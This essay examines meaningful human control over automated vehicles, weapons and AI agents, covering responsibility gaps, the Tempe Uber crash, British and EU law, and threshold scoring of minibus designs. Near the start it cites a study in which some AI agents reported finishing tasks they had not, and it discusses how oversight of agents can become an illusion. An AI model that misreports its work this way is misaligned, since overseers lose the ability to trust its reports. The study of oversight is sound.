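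The illusion of control is a more serious problem. Agendas, logs and inspection records look like evidence of control whether or not anybody uses them. Baum and colleagues concede that their requirements make the illusion easier to identify but do not prevent it. If people can stop reading prompts within a single session, as the experiment with the coding agent suggests, a weekly inspection could also become a formality.

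To check whether the agent responds to the agenda, an organisation can change one consideration, run the agent on the same messages in a safe environment and see whether its decisions change. This applies the tracking condition directly. To check whether the group leader inspects the results, the organisation can plant among the week's records a decision that breaks the agenda, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command, and see whether she notices.

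The proposal also requires staff, and Baum and colleagues warn that it will fail in practice if organisations do not give the people in charge enough time for inspection. They developed it for one person who supervises one or more agents. They do not extend it to institutions, oversight shared by several people or agents that negotiate with one another, so it cannot be applied directly to a military headquarters.

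Baum and colleagues do not think current agents meet their conditions. They cite a 2026 study in which Shapira and colleagues tried to make working agents fail and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not, so a person who checked only their reports would have missed the problem. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should put off high-risk uses that need this kind of oversight until the technology can support it.

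## Society's reasons and the person who answers for the outcome

The research-group leader in Baum and colleagues' example chooses her agent's purposes and also answers for what it does. With a driverless minibus, different people usually have these two roles. Legislators write the traffic rules, engineers turn them into software, and a company runs the service, while the passengers don't monitor the driving.

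The argument that better tracking weakens tracing holds only if the operator is the only person who can supply the understanding that tracing requires. For a vehicle, the obvious other candidates are designers, managers and regulators. Better tracking tends to give these people more influence over the vehicle, but influence alone does not make them fit to answer for what it does.

### Whose reasons a driverless car serves

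In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scheme, drivers typically hold the most proximal reasons. Governments hold distal ones, which they express in laws that limit and coordinate everyone else's plans. Road signs and traffic lights also convey reasons, because they reflect the road designers' intentions.

A human driver turns distal reasons into proximal ones as she drives. She wants to obey the law and keep the cyclist in front of her safe, so she waits for a gap before overtaking. If the car drives itself, somebody has to do much of this in advance. A law that requires drivers to leave cyclists enough room doesn't specify how many centimetres that means at 40 km/h in the rain, so an engineer or a regulator has to choose a figure. As the car serves more of society's reasons, its behaviour depends more on choices like this one and less on the person inside.

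Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the shift with John, a fictional driver who is going home on autopilot when his car steers around a wreck. He knows he should stop and help but doesn't feel like it. When the car begins to pull over, he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator, but the wheel spins loose and the pedals stop working. The car parks itself, and a voice tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help. A legal duty to rescue has overridden both his wish to accelerate and his plan to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend that cars enforce this duty, and they expect reasonable people to disagree about which reasons a car should serve.

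The case for automation starts from the 2016 Tesla crash, which showed that once a driver lets go of the controls, a partly automated car cannot reliably carry out his plan to arrive safely. A good enough driverless car would carry out that plan and also respond to the law and the safety of other road users. It could therefore be under more meaningful human control than a partly automated car, provided that its automation responds better to the relevant reasons.

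This conclusion rests on tracking. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave tracing largely to earlier work, though they see the danger of ignoring it. They criticise the traffic psychologist John Michon's older model of driving because it could count people as in control when their general plans are carried out "through processes they don't really understand or control". The same criticism would apply to a driverless car that served everybody's reasons well but nobody understood.

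Suppose a lorry hits John as he stands at the roadside in his safety vest. The legislators who created the duty to rescue expect to defend it, but they may not know how the car chooses where to park. The engineers do know, but they may regard the duty and its consequences as the legislators' responsibility. Although John's car has tracked society's reasons, it is hard to say who should answer for the result.

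### Divided understanding

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military case, the programmers know the weapon's limits, but only the commanders, who overestimate the weapon, feel responsible for its use. John's legislators and engineers are in the same position as those commanders and programmers.

The reply that somebody else can take the operator's place faces a serious objection. An army could add many programmers and commanders and still have no one who meets both parts of the tracing condition.

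The division is also more likely when responsibility moves away from the operator. People learn how an ordinary car behaves, and get used to answering for it, by driving it. In a large organisation, engineers learn about the system while managers and lawyers, who may work for a different company, deal with the consequences.

Giving somebody a formal role does not close the gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument that commanders keep enough control over autonomous weapons if they follow NATO's targeting procedures. A commander who followed them would use a weapon only where it behaves as intended, and one who ignored them would clearly be to blame. But this works only if commanders can judge where the weapon behaves as intended, and the commanders in the military case misjudge this. The army could train them better. It could also tell the programmers that they will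 have to answer for the weapon, but programmers do not decide where to use it.

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, find a similar division in three crashes: the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California in 2018, and an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the same year. They argue that the drivers could be expected to know they might be held responsible, but could not properly judge what they and the car could do together, because people who only monitor a car lose awareness and react late. The designers knew the limits of their systems, since they told drivers to keep watching. But according to Calvert and colleagues, the designers did not fully recognise their own responsibility, and many companies used disclaimers to protect themselves.

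The conclusion about the drivers is better supported than the one about the designers. A company that writes a disclaimer has usually thought about who might get the blame, and people can try to avoid blame even when they understand that others may legitimately blame them. If the designers understood that they could legitimately be blamed, the crashes are better evidence of people evading responsibility than of a gap in understanding. Training can correct a misunderstanding, but evasion calls for a law or a contract that the company cannot write itself.

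### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Even where the right people exist, they can be hard to find. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) lists the parties behind one automated car, including the driver, the carmaker, a supplier of digital systems, a supplier of machine learning, other drivers whose data the system learned from, a standards agency, the traffic authority and the body that licenses drivers.

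Bureaucracies and corporations had the problem of many hands long before AI. Machine learning makes it worse, because it adds contributors and makes their contributions harder to separate. A self-driving car might fail to detect a pedestrian because one person labelled some images carelessly, another raised a threshold to stop false alarms and a third skipped a review. Each lapse might have been harmless without the others. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be divided into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Having many contributors can cause either one, since investigators may be unable to find the responsible person, or the people with control may not be the ones who should have it.

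Sometimes people agree too quickly on one culprit. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator for an accident the operator had little control over. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also tolerated a recurring blockage for weeks because they did not want to shut the reactor down.

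Elish argues that the way regulators certify autopilots is another cause. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, as it did before Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure can only be attributed to the pilots. American rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how little of the flying the pilot does.

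Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. She expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when people look for a cause before investigators have found one.

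### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a Volvo with Uber's self-driving software, had a safety driver at the wheel to monitor the system and intervene if it failed.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, but the software did not recognise her as a pedestrian. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking for times when its software was driving, and had not designed the system to warn the driver to brake. Elish adds that the Volvo's own safety features, which were also off, would probably have stopped the car in time. The driver reacted less than a second before the impact.

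The car was travelling at about 69 km/h, a speed at which it would cover about 115 metres in six seconds. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed only about 26 metres to stop. Even with 1.3 seconds left, immediate braking at that rate would have cut the speed at impact to roughly 15 km/h. Both the driver and the software therefore had time to prevent Herzberg's death.

Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. In its final report in November 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had led the company to assess risks and supervise its drivers poorly, and to do too little about their tendency to become complacent. It listed Herzberg's crossing away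 from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as further factors.

Only the driver faced criminal charges. Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for charging the company, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. In 2020 they charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

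Even before the driver was charged, Elish saw her as a likely moral crumple zone. The description fits only in part, because the driver could have watched the road instead of her phone. But Uber relied on one person to stay alert through long, uneventful stretches, which decades of research had shown people do badly. Although it was reasonable to blame the driver for her own conduct, it is harder to justify that nobody who set up the test had to answer in court for theirs.

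The case also suggests that a crash can be traced to a person even when a prosecutor cannot prove a crime. Whoever decided to disable the emergency braking presumably knew what the car could no longer do, and was in a position to understand that others might blame them if it hit somebody. If one person met both parts of the tracing condition, the crash traces back to that person.

### What each reassignment restores

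If the operator should not carry all of the responsibility, there are several other places to put it. To compare them, it helps to ask which kind of responsibility is missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four:

- **Culpability** is blame for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control.
- **Moral accountability** is a person's duty to explain their reasons to others. A doctor who cannot tell a patient how an AI system reached a diagnosis is unable to fulfil it.
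- **Public accountability** is the duty of public officials to explain themselves to a public forum. It suffers when a government uses software from a private contractor that cannot or will not explain a refusal of benefits.
- **Active responsibility** is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals in the first place. An engineer who thinks only about technical performance neglects it.

The table applies these distinctions to four common ways of reassigning responsibility.

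| Reassignment | What it can restore | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Courts punish the operator | Culpability for the operator's own negligence | The designers' duty to explain and to prevent harm |
| The company pays whether or not it was at fault | Compensation for victims | Blame, explanation and much of the motive to prevent harm |
| Engineers and managers take on explicit duties, with training to match | Active responsibility and moral accountability | Culpability for harm that nobody could foresee |
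| A regulator approves the system and defends its decision in public | Public accountability | Whether officials understand a system that somebody else built |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are particularly critical of relying on compensation. It matters to victims, but a rich company may treat it as a cost of doing business, and a court acts only after somebody has proved harm. They use the term "legal solutionism" for the belief that new liability rules would be enough. They also doubt that explainable AI would be enough, because a user may have been unable to predict the behaviour of a system that experts can explain a year after an accident.

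Some philosophers think society can live with gaps in culpability. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse when nobody is to blame, and that people accept this if the builders took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept autonomous systems on similar terms, if the systems reduce the overall risk and failures are as rare as is technologically feasible.

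Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but they object to how Simpson and Müller set the standard. If "feasible" is a technical question, engineers decide how much risk the public has to bear. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite medical negligence, where courts have moved away from relying entirely on doctors to say what counts as reasonable care. The objection is fair, but a legislature could meet it by setting the standard itself. Simpson and Müller's argument would then still be a good reason not to search for a culprit after every accident.

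### Three strategies for mixed traffic

On city streets, control can move between designers, legislators and drivers. Automated cars have to share the streets with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who often cannot tell what the cars are about to do. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio examine three ways of dealing with this, which come from a 2020 article by Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids.

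Designers could make automated cars imitate human drivers, for example by exceeding the speed limit where everybody else does or edging forward to show that they intend to move. People would find the cars easier to predict, and pedestrians would be less tempted to step out and rely on the car to stop. Other drivers often ran into the back of Google's early test cars, possibly because the cars were hard to predict. Elish suggests that they may have been more cautious than the drivers behind expected.

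A car that imitates human drivers' speeding undermines the safety that speed limits protect, as well as democracy and accountability. Human drivers may break a rule to avoid a greater harm, but a court can ask them whether doing so was necessary and proportionate. A car that speeds because people usually speed has no such justification, and its designers have in effect repealed a law without the authority to do so. Perhaps an engineer could be made to answer for that decision, which would help with accountability, but only legislators could remove the democratic objection.

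People could adapt to the machines instead. Governments could require speed limiters and alcohol locks in ordinary cars, and pedestrians might wear devices that buzz when they are about to do something risky. This would make people more predictable but reduce their autonomy, dignity, freedom and privacy. It is also unjust to pedestrians, who did not choose to put automated cars on the road but would have to give up some safety or some freedom to benefit the people who ride in them.

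The remaining strategy is to keep drivers in operational control, so that a human takes over when a situation becomes difficult. Drivers would then lose much of the free time that automation is meant to give them, and innovation may slow. This strategy also brings back the dangers of a sudden handover. Manufacturers could then use contracts to make drivers responsible for monitoring that people cannot realistically do, which would turn them into moral crumple zones.

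Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio argue that these costs all arise because somebody loses control they ought to have or receives control they cannot use. They propose instead arranging the people involved in four levels, from bottom to top: pedestrians and cyclists, people in vehicles, manufacturers, and the road authority. The traffic system should respond to the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of all the levels above it.

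At a zebra crossing, cars would stop for a pedestrian who is crossing lawfully and take control from any driver who tried to keep going. If a pedestrian stood in the road just to block traffic, the people in the vehicles would have priority. They could sound the horn or steer carefully around the pedestrian, but the cars would still prevent them from hitting anyone because of the road authority's concern for safety.

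This rule improves on choosing one of the three strategies because it lets control depend on the situation. But it fits badly with the paper's demand that a system never respond to the reasons of people who are unsuitable as controllers. A four-year-old on a crossing understands neither the car nor her responsibility for it, yet the car must stop for her. The paper suggests educating pedestrians, which would not help here. A better answer is that the child does not need to be a controller. The car can stop because legislators and designers have good reason to protect children, and its behaviour can then be traced back to someone among them. This keeps the child safe without making her answerable, but tracing then depends entirely on people who are far from the crossing.

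### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, would place this burden on a company. The Act lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anybody controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Elected politicians therefore set the threshold, which partly answers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's objection to leaving it to engineers.

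Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the standard. Regulators can fine this company, order it to fix problems or suspend the authorisation. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the vehicle is driving itself, this person is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but remains responsible for things such as insurance and the vehicle's condition. The immunity can end if the vehicle signals the user to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle.

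The Act does much to prevent moral crumple zones, because it does not require people to watch a car that is supposed to drive itself. It also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. This should help drivers of partly automated cars understand what their cars can do. Inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them instead of assigning blame, which supports public accountability and active responsibility more than culpability.

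However, naming a company does not satisfy the tracing condition, because a company is not a person. A firm could hold an authorisation while its engineers and executives each had only part of the necessary understanding, as the programmers and commanders did. The Act partly addresses this by allowing regulations that require the company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the safety information it provides. That individual can face prosecution if the information is false or incomplete. The nomination satisfies the condition only if the company chooses somebody who understands the vehicle.

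The Act would not have given the driver in Tempe immunity. Her job was to monitor the car and intervene immediately, so the car would not have counted as driving itself.

Most of the new system is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026, and that it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Users would not have their immunity until then.

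## Setting a minimum for each condition

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets a standard for how safely a self-driving vehicle must drive, but none for how well any one person must understand it. A city buying self-driving minibuses could set both kinds of standard by choosing a minimum level for tracking and another for tracing, and rejecting any design that fell below either.

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Someone who satisfices takes the first acceptable option. The city can be more careful by using its minimum levels to rule out some designs and then comparing the rest.

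### The argument against compensation

The case for minimum levels has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A system that puts people's lives at stake is acceptable only if it is under meaningful human control.
2. Meaningful human control requires both tracking and tracing.
3. Tracking and tracing both come in degrees, and a system with too little of either fails that condition.
4. So a system with too little of either is unacceptable, however much it has of the other.
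5. So designers may trade tracking against tracing only among designs that have enough of both.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven support the first premise when they call meaningful human control necessary, though not sufficient, for a system to be morally good. The second premise is part of their definition. They support the third by saying that people may in practice need to set "a reasonable threshold" for how much reliability a particular purpose requires. They say this about tracking and offer no equivalent for tracing. But tracing also needs a threshold, because one person can understand a vehicle better than another and somebody has to decide how much understanding is enough.

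The tracking condition draws on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control, which also requires less than perfect responsiveness to reasons. They settled on "moderate" responsiveness, which lies between two standards they rejected. The stricter standard would require responsible people to be disposed to act on a sufficient reason whenever they have one. That would excuse everyone with a weak will, but a man who stays in bed when he knows he should be at work is still responsible for missing it. The looser standard would require a person to respond in only one imaginable situation. Someone so disturbed that only an absurd reason could have stopped him would then count as responsible.

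This supports setting a minimum below perfection, but not at any particular level. Fischer and Ravizza thought that people who act on one good reason show that they could have acted on others, but a minibus that stops for one pedestrian in ten shows no such general ability. The right level also depends on what the system is for. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a robot in healthcare should respond more readily to a user's distress than one in a commercial setting.

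Without minimum levels, a high score on one condition could offset a score near zero on the other. A city that added the scores would rate a minibus with 10 for tracking and 0 for tracing as highly as one with 5 for each. But better sensors cannot replace a person who understands the minibus and knows that they will have to answer for it.

However, the argument depends heavily on where the city sets the minimum. No amount of tracking can replace missing tracing, but extra tracking might well make up for tracing that is weaker than the city would like. The third premise rules this out only if the minimum is the point at which the condition fails. If the city sets the minimum at the level it would like to see, the argument does not justify rejecting a design that falls short.

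### When no design passes

If the city sets minimum levels of 6 for tracking and 5 for tracing, it should tie each number to a description that assessors can check. A 6 for tracking might mean that the minibus brakes for people in its path by day and by night, even if the driver or supervisor misses them. A 5 for tracing might mean that at least one named person has passed a test on the vehicle's limits and can explain what they will have to answer for.

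Manual driving fails on tracking, with a score of 4. Supervised automation and driverless operation pass on tracking but fail on tracing, with scores of 4 and 2. So the city has to reject all three designs, even though none is dominated.

The city could then deploy nothing, which is what Baum and colleagues recommend for high-risk AI agents that nobody can yet oversee effectively. But people will still travel, so the city has to compare the rejected designs with whatever people would use instead. If its present buses have human drivers and no warning system, they probably track worse than the manual design it rejected. Keeping the old buses could leave pedestrians in more danger than buying the new ones.

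The city could also lower a minimum. Lowering the tracing minimum by one point would admit supervised automation, and lowering the tracking minimum by two points would admit manual driving. The city might have a good reason to do this, such as discovering that its test for supervisors asked about mountain roads that the minibus will never use. The fact that no design passed is not a good reason, because a level that the city lowers whenever no design meets it doesn't work as a minimum. Simon observed that people tend to lower their standards when a search goes badly, but his observation doesn't justify doing so. The city can check its motives by asking whether it would have accepted the lower level if some other design had passed.

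Or the city could keep both minimums and look for a fourth design that meets them. Supervised automation is a natural place to start, since it falls short by only one point.

### Vagueness and sharp cut-offs

Nobody can say exactly how much understanding is enough, but a minimum can be useful even if it could reasonably have been set a little higher or lower. For example, no driver becomes dangerous at exactly the legal alcohol limit. Many countries set one anyway, because some amounts are clearly too high and drivers and the police need a rule.

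Scoring errors are a more practical worry. If each score could be off by a point, driverless operation would still fail on tracing and manual driving on tracking. But supervised automation might deserve a 5 for tracing, so the city should reassess it before rejecting it.

To judge tracking, assessors also need enough cases. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, give the example of mefloquine, a drug against malaria. Suppose the standard allows it to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One patient who hallucinates does not show that the drug has failed this standard, so regulators have to look at everyone who took it. Similarly, a single crash does not show that a minibus has fallen below its minimum for tracking, though the crash may reveal a fault that the city should fix.

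A sharp cut-off can also have odd results. With minimum levels of 6 and 5, the city would accept a minibus that scored exactly 6 and 5 but reject one that scored 10 and 4.9. The cut-off is defensible if it marks a real difference, for example if nobody at the second company passed the test. If understanding declines gradually, the city would do better to investigate near misses and require a published justification for any exception.

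Manufacturers may also stop improving a design once it passes. Simpson and Müller address this by demanding that failures be as rare as technology allows. A city could likewise require its supplier to keep improving a minibus that already meets both minimum levels.

People will disagree about who should set the minimum levels. Simpson and Müller give the task to public authorities, because the people whom a malfunctioning weapon might kill have not agreed to the risk. The same reasoning applies to the minibus, since pedestrians have not agreed to its risks either. But a city that is buying the minibus has an interest in a low standard, so a separate regulator may be a better choice.

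The exact minimums sometimes matter less than the people arguing about them think. Each of the three designs scores 4 or less on at least one condition. If a bus company wanted a tracking minimum of 5 and a pedestrians' group wanted 8, but both wanted a tracing minimum of 5, they would both reject all three designs.

### Tolerable risk

A different objection to the minimum for tracing is that a society can reasonably accept some harm for which nobody is to blame, as in Simpson and Müller's example of the collapsed bridge. They call the reliability required of an engineered system its "tolerance level", and setting it too high can use up money that would do more good elsewhere. They argue that an autonomous weapon could in principle be permissible even if it attacked one civilian for every 100 combatants.

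Such a weapon would still have to expose civilians to less risk than an all-human army would. A lower total number of deaths is not enough, because a policy could reduce the total by putting a minority in greater danger. To show this, Simpson and Müller start with two policies from the philosopher James Lenman and add two of their own. In each case, 20 million people begin with a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is 40.

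| Policy | Risk to each person afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everybody | 20 |
| Reduction at a minority's expense | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| Larger equal reduction | 1 in 2 million for everybody | 10 |

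The second policy saves more lives than the first, but a million people face five times their original risk. Simpson and Müller regard this as unfair. They accept the third policy if the fourth is unavailable, because it makes everybody safer than before. They argue that autonomous weapons could have the same effect by removing the risk to one country's soldiers while reducing the risk to the other country's civilians.

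A single tracking score for the whole service can hide an unfair distribution of risk. A driverless minibus might prevent many injuries among passengers but hit more cyclists than a human driver would. The city should therefore set a minimum score for each group of road users as well as for the whole service.

Simpson and Müller's argument allows deaths for which nobody is to blame, but it still requires people to understand the weapon. Regulators have to set the tolerance level and inspect the weapon, engineers have to build it to that level, and commanders have to use it only within the specified conditions, so all of them need to know a good deal about what it can do. Simpson and Müller also separate responsibility from blame. The company that sells mefloquine is responsible for the hallucinations the drug causes and may owe compensation, even if it did nothing wrong by selling a useful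 drug. A city could accept this argument and still keep its tracing minimum at 5.

### Welcome responsibility gaps

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and every option leaves something wrong, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it.

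People facing a tragic choice can pretend that it is not tragic, but that rewards ignorance. They can make the choice themselves, but they may suffer for years, and others may blame them unfairly. They can hand the choice to somebody else, who then suffers instead, as the people who review disturbing posts for social media companies do. A machine could make the choice without suffering. Danaher argues that people gain this advantage only if they accept that nobody is responsible for how the machine chooses. This includes responsibility beforehand, so no human has a duty to make the choice. He adds that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable, because nobody has to spell out which lives or values it sacrifices.

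The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disagrees. He thinks hospital managers who let a machine decide how to divide a budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice that follows is not, much as two parties may reasonably send a dispute to an arbitrator. He also thinks it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, whether or not they delegate it.

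Companies could abuse this reasoning by describing an ordinary failure as a tragic choice. Danaher mentions Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its algorithms when they helped advertisers target antisemites. He wants people to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it to a machine. If the machine then causes serious unexpected harm, social insurance funds could compensate the victims.

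Danaher's argument would not justify a low tracing score for a whole minibus service, because he limits it to tragic choices and to systems that people have good grounds to consider reliable. A minibus might face a tragic choice if it could avoid hitting a pedestrian only by endangering its passengers, but most of its decisions, such as how fast to drive in the rain, are not tragic choices. Somebody also has to understand the system well enough to judge its reliability, so most of the technical part of tracing is still required.

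Both arguments could also weaken the preventive role that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give tracing. Danaher could reply that nobody can prevent the harm in a tragic choice, since every option is harmful. That is true once the choice has arisen, but people can often stop it from arising. A hospital manager who will have to answer for a shortage of ventilators has a reason to buy more, and an engineer who will have to answer for a crash has a reason to make the minibus slow down while there is still time to stop.

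Peter Königs defends a more general tolerance of responsibility gaps, arguing that autonomous robots do create them but that they need not be a problem. *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* objects that this position makes no sense, because people who properly understand "responsibility" and "gap" cannot be indifferent to a responsibility gap. This objection depends largely on the word "gap". Königs could say instead that nobody is responsible, and whether that matters would still be an open question.

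### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). They argue that some harms are blameless, and that people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They add a logical argument in *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024). In a responsibility gap, blame would be fitting even though nobody could be blamed. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame somebody, and they hold that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.

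The last step is disputable, since people seem to have a reason to save a drowning child even when they cannot reach her. The argument also concerns only blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who reject the view that responsibility gaps are a false problem, could accept the argument and still point out that an official may be unable to explain a decision to the public.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when an agent's actual causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. A drunk driver has this gap because he can still steer the car but cannot respond properly to reasons for stopping. A machine that is not a moral agent should at least behave as if it responded to moral reasons.

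They use risk to decide how much control is enough. An agent has a control gap exactly when it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. A sober, careful driver may hit somebody because the sun is in her eyes, but the risk she imposed was acceptable. The acceptable risk may be lower for a machine, because we forgive people some flaws that are part of being human. So an automated minibus that was only as safe as a human driver might still have a control gap.

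This gives the city a different reason to set a minimum for tracing. It needs people who know how dangerous the minibus is and can make it safer, but it does not have to show that somebody would be to blame for every crash. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close control gaps before they cause harm.

They list four ways to close such a gap: meaningful human control, safety engineering, social control and machines that are themselves moral agents. In principle, engineers could make a minibus safe enough without much human control over it. But somebody would have to understand the minibus to know whether the engineers had succeeded, and to notice if a change to the streets or the software made it unsafe again. How much that person would have to understand depends on the risk. A slow minibus in its own lane could have a lower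 minimum for tracing than a fast one on every street in the city.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has put a requirement for human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The provider, which is the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to

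- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output; and
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

Article 14 works as a minimum in one respect, because a provider cannot make up for poor oversight with better accuracy. It requires oversight to be effective and the measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not set a general level. It comes closest to a fixed minimum for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it.

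Article 14 is also incomplete as a minimum for tracing. It covers much of the technical part, but it does not require overseers to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible. Nor does it require one person to meet both parts of the condition. The provider may know the system's limits while the employer's overseer expects to answer for the decisions, as with the programmers and commanders in the military case.

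Baum and colleagues interpret effective oversight of high-risk AI agents as including the agendas and inspections they propose. Providers would have to make these possible, and organisations using the agents would have to carry them out. Under the law, an organisation that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, but it is not yet clear whether writing an agenda for an agent would count as one.

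None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

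Even then, the Act will not cover purely military systems, and Article 14 will not apply directly to minibuses. The EU regulates motor vehicles through separate approval rules, and the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules. For now, a city that wants a minimum level of tracing would have to write it into its contract with the supplier.

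## Scoring and weighting the designs

Minimum levels rule out some designs but do not rank those that pass. A city with two acceptable minibuses, one better on tracking and the other better on tracing, still has to choose between them. Engineers often handle such choices with multi-criteria analysis, in which they score every design on each criterion, weight the criteria, and pick the design with the highest weighted total. This works only if the scores measure the right thing and somebody can justify the weights.

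### A cascade for tracing

The evaluation cascade in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* is the most explicit attempt to score tracing. It covers four aspects in a fixed order: operational control (A), human involvement (B), understanding of the system (C) and understanding of moral responsibility (D). Assessors rate everyone involved from 0 to 5 on each aspect and keep the highest rating. They then work from A to D, carrying forward the lower of the new rating and the result so far, so the final score is the lowest of the four ratings they kept.

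The worked example is a dual-mode vehicle, which either a human or an automated control system can drive. It gets 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement and 2 for each of the other aspects. The result falls from 5 to 4 to 2 and stays there, so the final score is 2 out of 5, whereas an average would be 3.25. A low rating on any aspect caps the total, so a high rating for operational control cannot compensate for a driver who does not understand the car.

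Aspect A fits badly with the rest of the theory, which allows meaningful human control without any operational control by a human. The paper attributes the scores of 5 and 4 to the vehicle's control system, although its own rule counts only human agents. If assessors applied that rule strictly to a driverless minibus, A would be close to 0 because nobody steers it. That would cap the total near 0, even if an engineer understood the minibus perfectly and accepted responsibility for it.

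A more serious problem is that the cascade takes the best person separately for each aspect. In the military case, the programmers understand the weapon and the commanders accept responsibility for it. Their ratings for C and D might look like this:

| Person | Understands the system | Understands own responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Commander | 1 | 5 | 1 |
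| Highest rating | 5 | 5 | |

The cascade would carry forward 5 for both aspects, but the tracing condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding, and the best any one person manages here is 1. The cascade never gives a lower score than the one-person rule, and it gives a higher one when the understanding is divided between people, which is the gap that tracing is supposed to reveal. Assessors can fix this by taking each person through the whole cascade and keeping the best final score. Under that rule, the dual-mode vehicle could score at most 2.

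Even with this flaw, a graded score is more useful to a designer than a yes-or-no verdict, because it shows how the design did on each aspect, such as 4 on one and 2 on another. Calvert and colleagues used yes-or-no verdicts for the three crashes they studied, and entered "no" on both conditions for the drivers and for the designers. But in their text they wrote that the designers satisfied the conditions "very limitedly, if at all", which is a statement of degree.

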